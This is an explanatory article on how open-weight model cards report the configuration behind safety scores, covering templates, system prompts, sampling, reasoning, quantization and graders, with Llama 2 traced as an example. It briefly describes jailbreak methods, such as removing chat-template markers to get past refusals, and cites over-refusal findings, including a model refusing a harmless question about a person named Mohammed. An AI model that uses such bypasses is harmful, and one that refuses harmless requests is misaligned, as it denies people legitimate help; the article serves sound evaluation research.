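# How open-weight model cards disclose the configuration used in safety testing, from Llama 2 to gpt-oss

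## What a safety score depends on and where developers report it

An open-weight model is a language model whose weights, the numbers it learned in training, anyone can download and run. Meta released Llama 2 as an open-weight model in July 2023, and OpenAI released two, called gpt-oss, in August 2025. Google, Mistral, Alibaba, DeepSeek and the Allen Institute for AI (AI2) also publish open-weight models. Developers usually publish the weights with a model card, a document that describes the model, its intended uses and its test results. Some cards are a single web page, while others rely on a long technical report that must be read alongside them.

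Many of these documents contain safety scores, typically the share of harmful requests that the model answered when it should have refused. A score depends on both the model's parameters and the test configuration: the text around each request, the rule for picking each word of the answer, and the judge who read the result. Changing one part of the configuration can change the score even when the parameters stay the same.

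### From a request to a score

Take a request of the kind a safety test might contain: "How do I break into my neighbour's house?"

The model receives that sentence as part of a longer string. A language model continues a sequence of tokens, which are words and fragments of words. Hugging Face, whose site hosts many open-weight models, stresses in its *Chat templates* documentation that this remains true after a developer has tuned the model for conversation. Software therefore has to turn the conversation into one string, which it does with a chat template. The template consists of fixed text and special tokens, which are reserved markers that show the model where one speaker stops and the next begins.

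Templates differ from model to model. The table shows the request in the Llama 2 format, from Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, and in the shortest form of harmony, the format OpenAI used to train gpt-oss. The table uses words in place of the markers.

| Order in the string | Llama 2 | gpt-oss (harmony) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a marker for the start of the text | a marker that opens a message |
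| 2 | a marker that opens the user's turn | the word "user", then a marker that separates this label from the content |
| 3 | How do I break into my neighbour's house? | How do I break into my neighbour's house? |
| 4 | a marker that closes the user's turn | a marker that closes the message |
| 5 | (the answer begins here) | a marker that opens a message and the word "assistant" (the answer begins here) |

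Harmony needs the extra tokens in the last row to show that an answer comes next, and Llama 2 does not. Hugging Face warns that if a tester omits them for a model that requires them, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it. Even models fine-tuned from the same base model, such as Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, can need different markers. Using the wrong markers makes performance drastically worse.

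The developer or the deployer (whoever builds a product on the model) may place a system prompt, a set of instructions such as "Refuse requests that facilitate crime", before the user's first message. In Llama 2's format, the system prompt sits inside the user's first turn, between its own two markers, and Meta describes it as optional. Harmony, the gpt-oss format, has two separate messages. The "system" message holds the model's identity, some dates, the available tools and the reasoning level, while the "developer" message holds what most people mean by a system prompt. "We used no system prompt" is therefore ambiguous for gpt-oss, since a tester could leave out the developer message and keep the system message.

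OpenAI's basic system message and Meta's sample prompt for Llama 3.1 both contain the current date. A test program that fills in the real date therefore gives the model a slightly different prompt every day, which is easy to overlook.

The reasoning level controls whether, or for how long, a model reasons before it answers. For gpt-oss, a line in the system message sets it to low, medium or high, and the default is medium. Other models have an on-off switch. *When Choices Become Risks* (2026), a study of safety failures on multiple-choice questions, covers 14 models but lists 15 model settings because it tests Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with thinking on and with it off.

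The model produces its answer one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the sampling parameters determine how the software picks one. Suppose only three tokens could open the reply to our request: "Sorry" (probability 0.70), which leads to a refusal, "First" (0.22), which leads to instructions, and "Houses" (0.08), which could lead to either.

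Temperature sharpens or flattens these odds. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and then divides by the total, so that the results again add up to 1:

new pᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

At temperature 0.5 the power is 2, so the three numbers become 0.49, 0.0484 and 0.0064. Dividing each by their sum, 0.5448, gives the second column of figures below. With top-p, the software ranks the tokens from most to least probable, keeps the smallest group of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, discards the rest and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1.

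| First token | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 2 | Temperature 1, top-p 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" | 70.0% | 89.9% | 52.7% | 76.1% |
| "First" | 22.0% | 8.9% | 29.5% | 23.9% |
| "Houses" | 8.0% | 1.2% | 17.8% | 0% |

The same model therefore starts to comply with the same request about 9% of the time at one temperature and about 30% at another. With top-p at 0.6, "Sorry" would be the only token left to choose from, so the model would always open with a refusal. Temperature 0 has the same effect because, by convention, the software then picks the most probable token at each step. Real runs are less consistent but show the same trend. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that models switched between refusing and complying at an average rate of 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1.

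Safety tests have no standard sampling settings. *Mood Matters* (2026), a study of how sentence form affects safety behaviour, lists the settings for each model family it tests: temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.9 for Llama 3, and temperature 0.7 and top-p 0.8 for Qwen 2.5. Where a developer recommends no settings, it uses 1.0 for both temperature and top-p. It also caps every answer at 300 tokens. Such a cap is part of the configuration because it may cut off a long answer before it reaches anything a judge would object to.

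The harness is the software that feeds test prompts to the model, supplies any tools, collects the answers and passes them on for scoring. It can change a test without the tester noticing. In one common harness, the tester has to turn on the chat template, and doing so also removes the space that the program otherwise puts between question and answer, according to lm-evaluation-harness' *Chat Templates*. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) reports experiments on a Qwen model accessed through a hosting company, Together, whose client software ended every system message with an instruction not to think. One test condition was meant to have an empty system prompt but still contained this instruction, so the paper labels that condition "no safety prompt" instead.

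Then a grader decides whether each answer is safe. The grader can be a person, a classifier or another language model. According to *Llama 2* (2023), the model's technical report, Meta had three people rate each answer from 5 (safe and very helpful) to 1 (a severe violation). An answer counted as a violation if a majority rated it 1 or 2. The annotators agreed closely on Llama 2's own answers, but Meta cautions that the results depend on subjective guidelines and raters.

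OpenAI used language models as graders for gpt-oss. Model graders are cheaper than human graders, but they add a second configuration to the test because they have their own prompt and temperature. *When Choices Become Risks* graded each answer with three differently worded versions of the grading prompt and sent disagreements to three of its authors. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a paper on multilingual safety training, sets its judging models to temperature 0 to keep their decisions stable. The score also depends on which text the grader sees. A gpt-oss answer has an "analysis" channel for reasoning and a "final" channel for the user, and OpenAI warns that it did not train the reasoning to the same safety standard. A harness that sent both channels to the grader could well report a worse safety score.

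The violation rate is the share of test prompts to which the model gives an answer that the grader judges unsafe. Meta's test set for Llama 2 had 1,351 single-turn prompts and 623 longer conversations, so 40 violations would be a rate of about 2%. Some developers instead report the share of prompts without a violation. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) calls this metric "not_unsafe". The larger model scored 0.692 for non-violent illicit requests on the harder of two test sets, which is a violation rate of about 31%.

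A model can get a violation rate of zero by refusing every request, and short answers can also lower the rate. *Llama 2* notes that Falcon, a rival model, produced little unsafe content partly because its answers were only a sentence or two long. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) therefore measures the violation rate on adversarial prompts and also measures false refusals, meaning refusals of acceptable requests, on borderline prompts. The two rates are only meaningful together if they come from the same configuration, because a strict system prompt could easily lower the violation rate while causing more false refusals.

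### Hosted models and downloaded models

All of this applies to any language model. It bites harder when the weights are public.

A company that hosts its own model applies the template and decides which settings customers can change. Some services don't let customers change the temperature. The company can also add filters that catch harmful requests or answers. Model-level testing covers the model alone, while system-level testing includes these filters. If the company tests the same configuration it sells, its score roughly describes what customers get.

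People who download weights choose the system prompt, temperature, reasoning level and any filters themselves, and they can edit the template. OpenAI tells people who run gpt-oss through an API or a provider such as Ollama that they don't need to handle the formatting, but those who build their own software must get it right themselves. OpenAI says it published a "model card, rather than a system card" because other people will build the systems around gpt-oss, and that some of them will need extra safeguards to match the protections in its own products.

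People often choose settings without knowing it, by leaving the defaults in place. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) set the temperature to 0.01 because one model produced near-gibberish at exactly 0. For the open models, it used the chat templates from vLLM, a program for running language models, and it left unspecified parameters at the serving software's defaults. Ordinary deployers probably rely on defaults too, since even safety researchers do.

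The configuration used in safety testing matters for open-weight models because most people who download them are not trying to break them. A firm that wants to put a model in front of customers needs to know whether the published score will hold under its own system prompt and temperature, and it cannot begin to work that out without knowing the ones the developer used. The configuration matters less for judging the risk from attackers. OpenAI concedes that determined attackers could retrain a model until it stops refusing, so a violation rate under default settings is poor evidence of what they could achieve.

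### Where developers report the settings

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu et al., 2018) proposed the model card as a document of one or two pages with nine sections, several of them about evaluation. Developers would name the test datasets, explain why they chose them and describe any preprocessing. They would also report the metrics, the decision thresholds and some account of uncertainty, such as an average over five runs. Another section would cover the factors that affect performance, including groups of people, instruments such as the camera lens in face detection, and surroundings such as lighting and humidity.

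The original model card proposal gave two worked examples, a smile detector and a classifier for toxic comments. Neither takes a system prompt or samples its output, so the proposal has no entry for system prompts or sampling settings. Its spirit plainly covers them, since a chat template is as much a part of the instrument as a lens is, and the smile detector's card does give the threshold behind its error rates. But a developer can fill in all nine headings and leave out the temperature. Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) object in *EvalCards* that, for language models in general, the original format does not require developers to link each result to its prompting set-up and has no dedicated structure for safety evaluations. *Fairness Failure in Generative Models is an Evaluation Problem* (2026) compares model cards with documentation formats for datasets, AI services and experiments,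 and finds that none treats the evaluation protocol as a separate item to disclose.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Of these, 498 had a card of some kind and 376 had fields specific to safety. Those fields often contained only a general warning that the model may produce harmful content, with no description of how the model was tested.

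Where a developer does disclose the configuration, it may be in any of these places:

- The main text of the technical report, which is where Meta describes the grading of Llama 2.
- The report's appendix. Llama 2's formal model card is itself a table in an appendix, and under "Evaluation Results" it has only pointers back to sections of the paper.
- The model card page. On Hugging Face this is a text file with a header of metadata, and it may give recommended settings along with results.
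- The evaluation code, if the developer has released it. Code can contain the exact prompts and parameters, provided that it is the version the developer ran.
- The files that come with the weights. The chat template travels with the tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, and a generation configuration file often holds default sampling parameters.

A reader may have to check every place where a developer reports evaluation details. Dhar and colleagues tried to assemble these details for one of the OLMo 2 models from AI2, which discloses more than most developers. They used the technical report, the model card and the evaluation repository, and often still had to look up other papers to learn which metric a score used. The safety result was a single average over six datasets.

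A developer may state a setting for the safety test itself, state it once for the whole document, leave it recoverable only from the released files, or not disclose it at all. Settings taken from the files need the most care because they may differ from those used in the test. For example, a generation configuration may set a default temperature of 0.6 for users when the developer ran the safety test at 0. Chat templates can also mislead, because software may add text that the tester never wrote. An example in Hugging Face's *Templates for Chat Models*, an older documentation page, has to switch off a default system prompt before it can format a plain message.

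## How far each setting can move a safety score

When a developer omits the temperature from a model card, the missing value may have little effect on the safety score or may determine it. Researchers measure a setting's effect by changing it while keeping the weights and test prompts the same, then comparing the violation rates. They have done this for every setting covered here, mostly on models with around 8 billion parameters, which take little compute to run thousands of times. Some experiments used plain harmful requests, and others used jailbreaks, which are requests reworked to get past a model's refusals. Few included harmless requests, so there is little evidence of how these settings affect false refusals.

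### System prompt

*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* tested Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B with and without a four-sentence system prompt that told it to help with benign requests and refuse harmful ones. The model answered 313 harmful requests five times each in both conditions. It gave 10 unsafe answers out of 1,565 (0.6%) with the prompt and 93 (5.9%) without it. At 25 answers per request, it gave 46 unsafe answers out of 7,825 (0.6%) with the prompt and 485 (6.2%) without it.

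A prompt with a few sentences of instruction cut the violation rate by about nine-tenths. If a developer tested with a similar prompt and didn't mention it, anyone who ran the model without one could expect nine or ten times the published rate.

But system prompts don't always improve a safety score. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B on 100 harmful requests, using an automated jailbreak that keeps altering a request until the model complies. It succeeded on 77% of the requests with a system message and 47% without one. The researchers present this as a reason to follow developers' instructions about system prompts. The Qwen and Llama experiments used different models, requests and system prompts, so it is hard to say why the effects were opposite. A reader who knows only that a developer used a system prompt can't tell whether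 it raised or lowered the score.

### Chat template

The best-known experiment on templates is *ChatBug* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which sent 520 harmful requests to four open-weight models of the time with the correct template, another model's template, and no template markers. A classifier graded the answers. With the correct template, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B gave no unsafe answers. With no markers, about an eighth of Llama 2's answers and half of Llama 3's were unsafe.

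Borrowed templates raised the two Llama models' rates of unsafe answers much less, by about three points at most. Mistral 7B answered 23% of the requests unsafely with its own template and 56% with none, but under 10% with either of two borrowed templates. A tester who used one of those borrowed templates would therefore have reported Mistral 7B as safer than it is with its own.

Jiang and colleagues were worried about attackers who drop the markers on purpose, but a tester who forgets to turn on the template in the harness also drops them.

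Smaller mistakes can also change the score. Llama 2 begins every answer with a space token that doesn't show up in the finished text. When Beyer and colleagues accounted for this token, their jailbreak succeeded on 91% of requests. Leaving it out made the model look safer, because the attack then targeted a string the model would not naturally produce and succeeded on only 63%.

The jailbreak succeeded on 77% of requests with the version of the Llama 3.1 template that Meta recommends and on 85% with the default version in Hugging Face's software. Both are reasonable versions to use. With only 100 requests, each figure has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, so the difference may be chance.

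### Temperature and the number of samples

Temperature has little effect on the average safety score. *The Instability of Safety* tested four open-weight models from Meta, Alibaba and Google on 876 harmful prompts, at four temperatures and with five random seeds (numbers that fix the software's random choices). As the temperature rose, models switched between refusing and complying with the same prompt more often, but they did not comply more often overall. The compliance rate was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0%. The paper suggests that high temperatures may produce less coherent answers that never engage with the request.

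A simpler reason may also be that changes in the model's responses roughly cancel out across a large set of prompts. A higher temperature makes a model comply more often with prompts it usually refuses, as in the burglary example, but also refuse more often when it usually complies.

The verdict on any single prompt is much less stable than the overall rate. For Llama 3.1 8B, the verdict on one answer matched the majority verdict across five answers 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% of the time at temperature 1. A developer who samples once at temperature 1 will therefore misjudge about one prompt in ten, even if the overall rate is right. The unstable prompts also cluster by topic. Of the prompts that a keyword search tagged as copyright requests, 89% were unstable, while none of the 15 self-harm prompts were.

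Testing at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable token, makes results more consistent, but Beyer and colleagues argue that it measures the wrong thing. Chatbots normally run at higher temperatures, where a model that refuses at temperature 0 may still give a harmful answer in a meaningful share of samples.

That makes the number of samples important. Suppose a prompt draws an unsafe answer with probability p each time. The chance that N independent samples are all safe is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of seeing at least one unsafe answer is:

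1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is 2%, there is a 98% chance that a single sample won't show the problem. The chance that at least one of fifty samples shows it is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%.

| Samples per prompt | Chance of at least one unsafe answer (p = 2%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 5 | 10% |
| 25 | 40% |
| 50 | 64% |
| 150 | 95% |

If every prompt in a test set has this 2% probability, a developer who samples each prompt 50 times and reports the share of unsafe answers will get about 2%. Another developer who takes the same samples but counts a prompt as failed if any of its answers was unsafe will get about 64%. Both figures are correct, but a reader can't compare them unless the model cards state the number of samples and the counting rule. The jailbreak rates from Beyer and colleagues use the second rule, counting a request as broken if any attempt succeeds.

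Running each prompt more times can expose many more failing prompts, even when the share of unsafe answers barely changes. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* ran 5,694 prompts through Qwen 2.5 7B five times each, and then another 150 times each. The share of unsafe answers went from 7.50% to 7.54%, while the number of prompts that failed at least once doubled, from 771 to 1,554. For Google's Gemma 3n E4B, the share stayed at 0.63% while the number of failing prompts rose from 84 to 290.

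If every prompt had the same 7.5% risk of failure, five samples per prompt would have found at least one failure on about 1,840 prompts for Qwen, and 150 samples would have found one on nearly all of them. The real counts are lower because the failures come from a minority of prompts. Five samples per prompt are plenty to estimate the average failure rate on a test set this large, but far too few to identify the prompts that can fail.

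The formula also assumes independent samples, but samples at temperature 0 are close to copies of each other, though not always exact ones. In *The Instability of Safety*, Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical answers at temperature 0 for 73% of prompts, while Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 18%. Answers to the same prompt probably vary because of rounding differences in the hardware's arithmetic.

### Reasoning on or off

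Qwen3's reasoning can be switched on or off, so a tester can compare both modes on the same weights. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) made this comparison at four model sizes in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, grading only the final answers. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) made it at three sizes, using 2,000 harmful queries from a jailbreak dataset.

| Qwen3 model | Unsafe, reasoning off | Unsafe, reasoning on | Source |
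|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 47.1% | 52.8% | Latif and colleagues |
| 1.7B | 31.7% | 40.8% | Latif and colleagues |
| 4B | 16.4% | 18.9% | Latif and colleagues |
| 8B | 18.3% | 20.0% | Latif and colleagues |
| 8B | 35.4% | 41.4% | *When Models Outthink Their Safety* |
| 14B | 32.3% | 35.6% | *When Models Outthink Their Safety* |
| 32B | 30.9% | 41.5% | *When Models Outthink Their Safety* |

Reasoning raised the violation rate by 2 to 11 points in every row, although the 8B result from Latif and colleagues was not statistically significant. The 8B model's violation rate is about twice as high in one study as in the other, a much larger difference than turning reasoning on makes. The two studies used different prompts and graders.

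A reasoning model can also fail to produce a final answer, for example by using up its token allowance while still reasoning. Latif and colleagues do not count a missing answer as a refusal. When they kept only the prompts that got a final answer in both modes, the increases were almost the same.

*SafeRBench* (2025), however, found that reasoning made the smallest and largest Qwen3 models riskier but the mid-size ones safer, with more refusals and less usable harmful detail. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) reports that Qwen3-8B still wrote 4,062 tokens on average for competition maths problems with reasoning off, compared with 11,394 with it on. If the model still reasons somewhat when the setting is off, comparisons like these may understate the effect of reasoning.

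By contrast, more reasoning seems to make gpt-oss safer. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested gpt-oss on requests whose harmful purpose becomes clear only when the model puts several pieces together. With the shortest prompts, the larger model's share of safe outcomes was 72% at low reasoning, 91% at medium and 92% at high. Across prompt lengths, the shares were 27%, 65% and 80%. These requests probably overstate the benefit of reasoning, because a model that doesn't work out what someone is asking for has no reason to refuse. But *BiasTrace* (2026), which tested for social bias, also found fewer biased answers from the larger model at medium than at low. At low, the model often skipped reasoning altogether, and its median reasoning length was zero tokens.

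When a developer reports a gpt-oss score without the reasoning level, readers could therefore be missing a difference of 20 to 50 points on some tests. Most of that difference is between low and medium, but going from medium to high still added about 16 points across prompt lengths.

### Quantization

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits so that a model fits on cheaper hardware. It is easy to overlook because people tend to think of a quantized model as the same as the original. Developers typically release weights at 16 bits, and many people who run models on their own computers use 4-bit versions.

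*Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025) compares four quantization methods on two models, using 1,067 prompts chosen to be difficult. The table shows the share of answers that a model grader classified as safe.

| Version | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 93.1% | 84.8% |
| 4-bit, AWQ | 89.5% | 83.1% |
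| 4-bit, QUIK | 93.3% | 76.4% |
| 4-bit, QUIP# | 84.4% | 79.5% |
| 2-bit, AQLM | 89.0% | 77.9% |
| 2-bit, QUIP# | 84.3% | 70.1% |

The quantization method matters as much as the number of bits. At 4 bits, QUIK did not lower Llama's safety score but lowered Mistral's by 8 points, while AWQ lowered Mistral's score the least of any 4-bit method but lowered Llama's by nearly 4. Anyone repeating a test therefore needs to know the method as well as the number of bits.

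Five linguists also graded some of the Llama answers by hand. They judged 7.4% unsafe at 16 bits and 7.8% with QUIK at 4 bits, effectively no change. With QUIP# at 2 bits, unsafe answers rose to 13.5%, and gibberish or repeated text rose from 0.7% to 6.3% of answers. The model was getting worse overall, which a violation rate alone would not show.

Beyer and colleagues saw a small change in the opposite direction. Their jailbreak succeeded on 71% of requests against Llama 3.1 8B at 8 bits and 77% at 16 bits. The difference is again within the margin of error for 100 requests.

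### Grader

The settings covered so far change what the model writes. A different grader can change the score while the answers stay exactly the same.

Beyer and colleagues compared two widely used model graders on almost 5.3 million answers. The graders' violation rates differed by up to 24 points depending on the model, and by up to 25 depending on the jailbreak. The models in the comparison across models all descended from Mistral 7B. Because grader bias varies by model instead of shifting every score equally, it can make even closely related models look further apart, or closer together, than they are.

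Two graders with identical instructions can produce meaningfully different safety scores. *The Instability of Safety* used Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku to sort the same 35,005 answers into refusals, partial answers and full compliance. The graders agreed on 89% of the answers, but Llama classified 13.0% as less than a full refusal, while Claude classified 19.6% that way.

Counting partial answers as violations changes the score even more. By the Llama grader's labels, it raises the violation rate from 5.6%, when only full compliance counts, to 13.0%. A developer who reports "unsafe" answers without defining the word could be using either definition.

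Older methods produced more extreme results. Jiang and colleagues graded every answer with a classifier and by searching for stock refusal phrases, counting any answer without one as harmful. For Vicuna 7B, an early chat model, removing the template led to a violation rate of about 90% by phrase matching and about 40% by the classifier. With the correct template, the two methods were within 2 points of each other. A crude grader can work well on normal output but fail badly when a change of settings makes the output strange.

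Graders can also miss harm entirely. In *From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms*, Chehbouni, Roshan and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2's chat models harmless sentences to complete, each containing a name associated with a demographic group. They trained the same kind of toxicity classifier that Meta had used for Llama 2, and it scored every answer as non-toxic. Human annotators found that 3% of answers from the two smaller models and 9% from the largest were harmful refusals. When asked what activity Mohammed had signed his children up for, one model declined and said it could not promote violence. The classifier presumably missed such answers because they are polite.

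Human graders are also an imperfect standard. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, the automatic grader and a human grader, who was one of the paper's authors, agreed on only 80% of 200 answers. The evidence supports Latif and colleagues' warning against treating absolute rates from different graders as interchangeable.

### Which settings matter most

The table ranks the settings by the largest percentage-point change in the comparisons above. It covers only open-weight models and leaves out phrase matching. Including phrase matching would raise the grader's figure to about 50 and the template's to 85.

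| Setting | Largest change | Direction | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning level | 53 | More reasoning is mostly less safe for Qwen3, safer for gpt-oss | *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* |
| Chat template | 50 | Less safe with none; either way with the wrong one | Jiang and colleagues |
| System prompt | 30 | Either way | Beyer and colleagues |
| Grader | 25 | Either way | Beyer and colleagues |
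| Quantization | 15 | Mostly less safe, sometimes no change | Kharinaev and colleagues |
| Temperature | No consistent change | Less stable verdicts | *The Instability of Safety* |

The number of samples per prompt doesn't fit in the ranking because its effect depends on the metric. Taking more samples barely changes the share of unsafe answers but greatly increases the share of prompts that fail at least once.

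The evidence is stronger for the bottom of this ranking than for the top. Fairly large tests on more than one model found that temperature and 4-bit quantization had modest effects. Reasoning ranks first only because of gpt-oss, since the reasoning switch moved Qwen3's rates by at most 11 points. The template ranks second because of a test in which researchers removed it completely from a model released in 2024. A developer testing its own model is unlikely to leave out the template by mistake, although an outsider re-running the test might. For a developer's own scores, failing to disclose the system prompt, the grader or, where a model has one, the reasoning level is probably more serious than failing to disclose the template.

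The evidence is too thin to rank the grader, the system prompt and reasoning by the size of their effects. The grader's figure comes from millions of answers, while the system prompt's comes from 100 requests to one model. The system prompt's effect on plain requests to Qwen was only about 5 percentage points, but that was a ninefold difference, so the ranking depends on whether one compares points or multiples. Reasoning is just as hard to rank, because its largest effect comes from one unusual kind of request and the direction of the effect differs between model families.

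Ranking the settings properly would require varying them all on the same model with the same prompts. The closest to this is the jailbreak experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, where removing the system message moved the result by 30 points, changing the template version by 8, and switching to 8-bit precision by 6. Only the effect of removing the system message is clearly larger than chance variation.

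## How to find the configuration behind a safety score, with Llama 2 as the example

Before faulting a developer for leaving out a setting, a reader has to check that it is actually missing. This takes time because the settings behind one score may be spread across a paper, an appendix and a code repository, alongside similar settings for different tests. Meta's Llama 2 paper is detailed and more than 75 pages long, yet readers will find it hard to work out how Meta ran its main safety test.

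### The procedure

The search goes one score at a time:

1. Choose a published score, and write down the exact model, the metric and the number of test prompts.
2. List the settings that could have affected it: the system prompt, chat template, sampling parameters, cap on answer length, number of answers per prompt, numerical precision, harness, filters and grader, plus the reasoning level if the model has one.
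3. Look for each setting in the main text of the technical report, then in its appendices, the model card, the evaluation code and, last, the files that come with the weights.
4. Give each setting one of four disclosure grades.
5. Beside each grade, note which test the developer's statement describes.

The search starts with the strongest evidence. A methods section comes before the shipped files because it describes what the developer did, while the files may contain only defaults for users.

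| Disclosure grade | What the reader has found |
|---|---|
| Stated for the test | The developer gives a value and ties it to this score |
| Stated for the document in general | The developer gives a value for a group of tests that seems to include this one |
| Recoverable from released files | No document gives a value that applies, but the code or the shipped files contain one |
| Absent | None of the five places contains a value that applies |

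A value that clearly belongs to a different test gets no grade, but it is still worth recording as a clue, since developers often reuse settings. Most mistakes in this kind of search probably come from skipping the fifth step and assuming that a temperature found somewhere in the paper applies throughout.

Prompt counts are a good way to tell tests apart. If a developer describes a test with 4,000 prompts in one place and one with 2,000 in another, the settings for the first may not apply to the second.

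### Choosing one score from the Llama 2 paper

*Llama 2* reports at least six kinds of safety result. Human raters produced a violation rate and a mean rating. Automatic benchmarks measured toxicity. Reward models, which Meta trained to predict human preferences, scored answers for safety. Meta used a classifier to count false refusals. It also hired people to attack the model and counted how many prompts per person per hour drew a violating answer. For the 7B model, that rate fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds.

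Meta calls the violation rate the main metric of its safety evaluation, so it is the score to trace. It comes from 1,974 prompts, 623 of which are multi-turn conversations. Meta reports the rates only as bars in a chart, so readers have to estimate the values. One bar is for a 34B model that Meta held back for lack of time to red-team it sufficiently, so people who downloaded the released models could not check that result.

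On the five-point scale, ratings of 1 and 2 count as violations, while a 3 means that the answer was safe but either unhelpful or flawed in some other major way. A needless refusal therefore lowers the mean rating without raising the violation rate. Falcon and the 34B Llama 2 model had similar violation rates, but Falcon's mean rating was 3.88 and the Llama 2 model's was 4.45. A system prompt that made a model more cautious could lower many answers from 5 to 3 without changing the violation rate, which is the main metric.

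### What Meta states about this test

Meta describes the grading well and defines each rating. The three raters' agreement on Llama 2's answers averaged 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was lower for models with more violations, such as Vicuna. Meta also warns that its content standards probably favour its own models.

The same section doesn't list a system prompt, temperature, top-p or cap on answer length. The natural place to look next is appendix A.4, which covers safety. It contains reward-model examples, instructions that Meta used in safety training, false refusals, details of the automatic benchmarks and a dozen prompts from the human safety test. It doesn't describe how Meta generated the answers for that test.

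Some of the sample prompts are less hostile than "adversarial" suggests. One asks how to find out if you have cancer, and another asks for a plan to make money in options trading. Both belong to a category that Meta calls unqualified advice. Llama 2 had relatively more violations in this category, sometimes because its answer lacked a disclaimer such as "I am not a professional". A system prompt could easily affect whether a model adds such a disclaimer.

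Published answers can also contain evidence of the configuration. In an example from Meta's helpfulness test, the 13B model introduces itself as a "helpful and respectful assistant", which echoes the system prompt for that test almost word for word. The 70B model's sample answer from the safety test, a refusal to explain how to start a car without a key, contains no similar wording. This is only weak evidence that the safety test had no system prompt, since most answers given under a system prompt don't repeat it.

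### Settings that belong to other tests

The Llama 2 paper reports that Meta used a temperature of 0.1 and a top-p of 0.9 for the automatic benchmarks on its pretrained models, which had not yet been trained for conversation. The safety score comes from human raters judging the chat models on a different test set. Meta later reports the same automatic benchmarks for the chat models without repeating the settings. It is reasonable to assume that the settings stayed the same for those benchmarks, but applying them to the human evaluation is a guess.

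Meta's description of its test harness may not cover the safety tests either. Meta writes that it used an internal library "for all the evaluations", but that sentence introduces academic benchmarks such as maths and reading comprehension, again on pretrained models.

The system prompt is harder to judge. Appendix A.3.7 gives the exact prompt for each model in a human evaluation. Llama 2's prompt begins with the instruction to "Always answer as helpfully as possible, while being safe" and forbids harmful, unethical, toxic and illegal content. It also includes instructions to explain when a question makes no sense and not to give false information.

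The appendix also gives the limits on answer length. Meta allowed answers of up to 1,000 tokens when comparing Llama 2 with other open models, and dropped prompts longer than that. For comparisons with ChatGPT and Google's PaLM, it generated a second set of answers with limits of 2,000 tokens.

These settings seem at first to belong to another test. The appendix's set of more than 4,000 prompts covers factual questions, writing tasks, recommendations and similar requests. The comparison with ChatGPT used 1,917 single-turn prompts and 2,256 conversations, very different from the counts in the safety test. Its raters also chose the better of two answers shown side by side, whereas the safety raters scored each answer.

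In the main text, however, Meta says it asked people to rate the models on helpfulness and safety, refers readers to A.3.7 for the methodology, and points to the later section for the safety results. This can be read to mean that one method covers both tests.

I̶t seems likely that Meta used the same system prompt for both.

In the paper, Meta treats the system prompt as Llama 2's own. It explains that it gave the prompt to ChatGPT, PaLM and Falcon because they had none. If Meta considered the prompt part of the model, it would have had little reason to remove it for the safety test. "Stated for the document in general" is therefore a fair grade, though a stricter reader could defend "absent".

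If Meta did use these prompts in the safety test, they would also affect the comparison between models. Llama 2, ChatGPT, PaLM and Falcon would all have received an explicit instruction to avoid harmful content. The prompts for MPT and Vicuna, two other open models, asked for honest, detailed or polite answers and did not mention harm. Meta reports that Llama 2's violation rates were comparable to or lower than those of the other models, with ChatGPT and Falcon next and the two models without a safety instruction last. The published results can't separate the effect of the prompts from differences in how safe the models were.

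### What the code and files add

Meta released code with the weights and says it provides examples to help developers "replicate our safe generations". Nothing else in the Llama 2 paper links the safety results more closely to particular software.

The chat template is easy to recover from this code. It also appears in PyTorch's *Source code for torchtune.models.llama2._prompt_template*, where a comment gives Meta's repository as the origin. Mintlify's *Text Generation*, a guide to the Llama 2 code, shows that the main generation function defaults to a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.9. The function has no default for the maximum answer length, so the caller has to choose one.

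Defaults can also contradict each other. A configuration file that came with a Llama 2 base model on Hugging Face set the temperature to 0.9 and top-p to 0.6, instead of a temperature of 0.6 and top-p of 0.9. This looks like an accidental swap.

The reader now has three pairs of temperature and top-p values, but none is identified as the pair used in the safety test. The burglary request shows how much their effects can differ on a single prompt. This example uses the same starting probabilities as before and applies temperature before top-p.

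| Where the values come from | Temperature | Top-p | "Sorry" | "First" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper, benchmarks on pretrained models | 0.1 | 0.9 | 100% | 0% |
| Default values in the code | 0.6 | 0.9 | 87.3% | 12.7% |
| Configuration file on Hugging Face | 0.9 | 0.6 | 100% | 0% |

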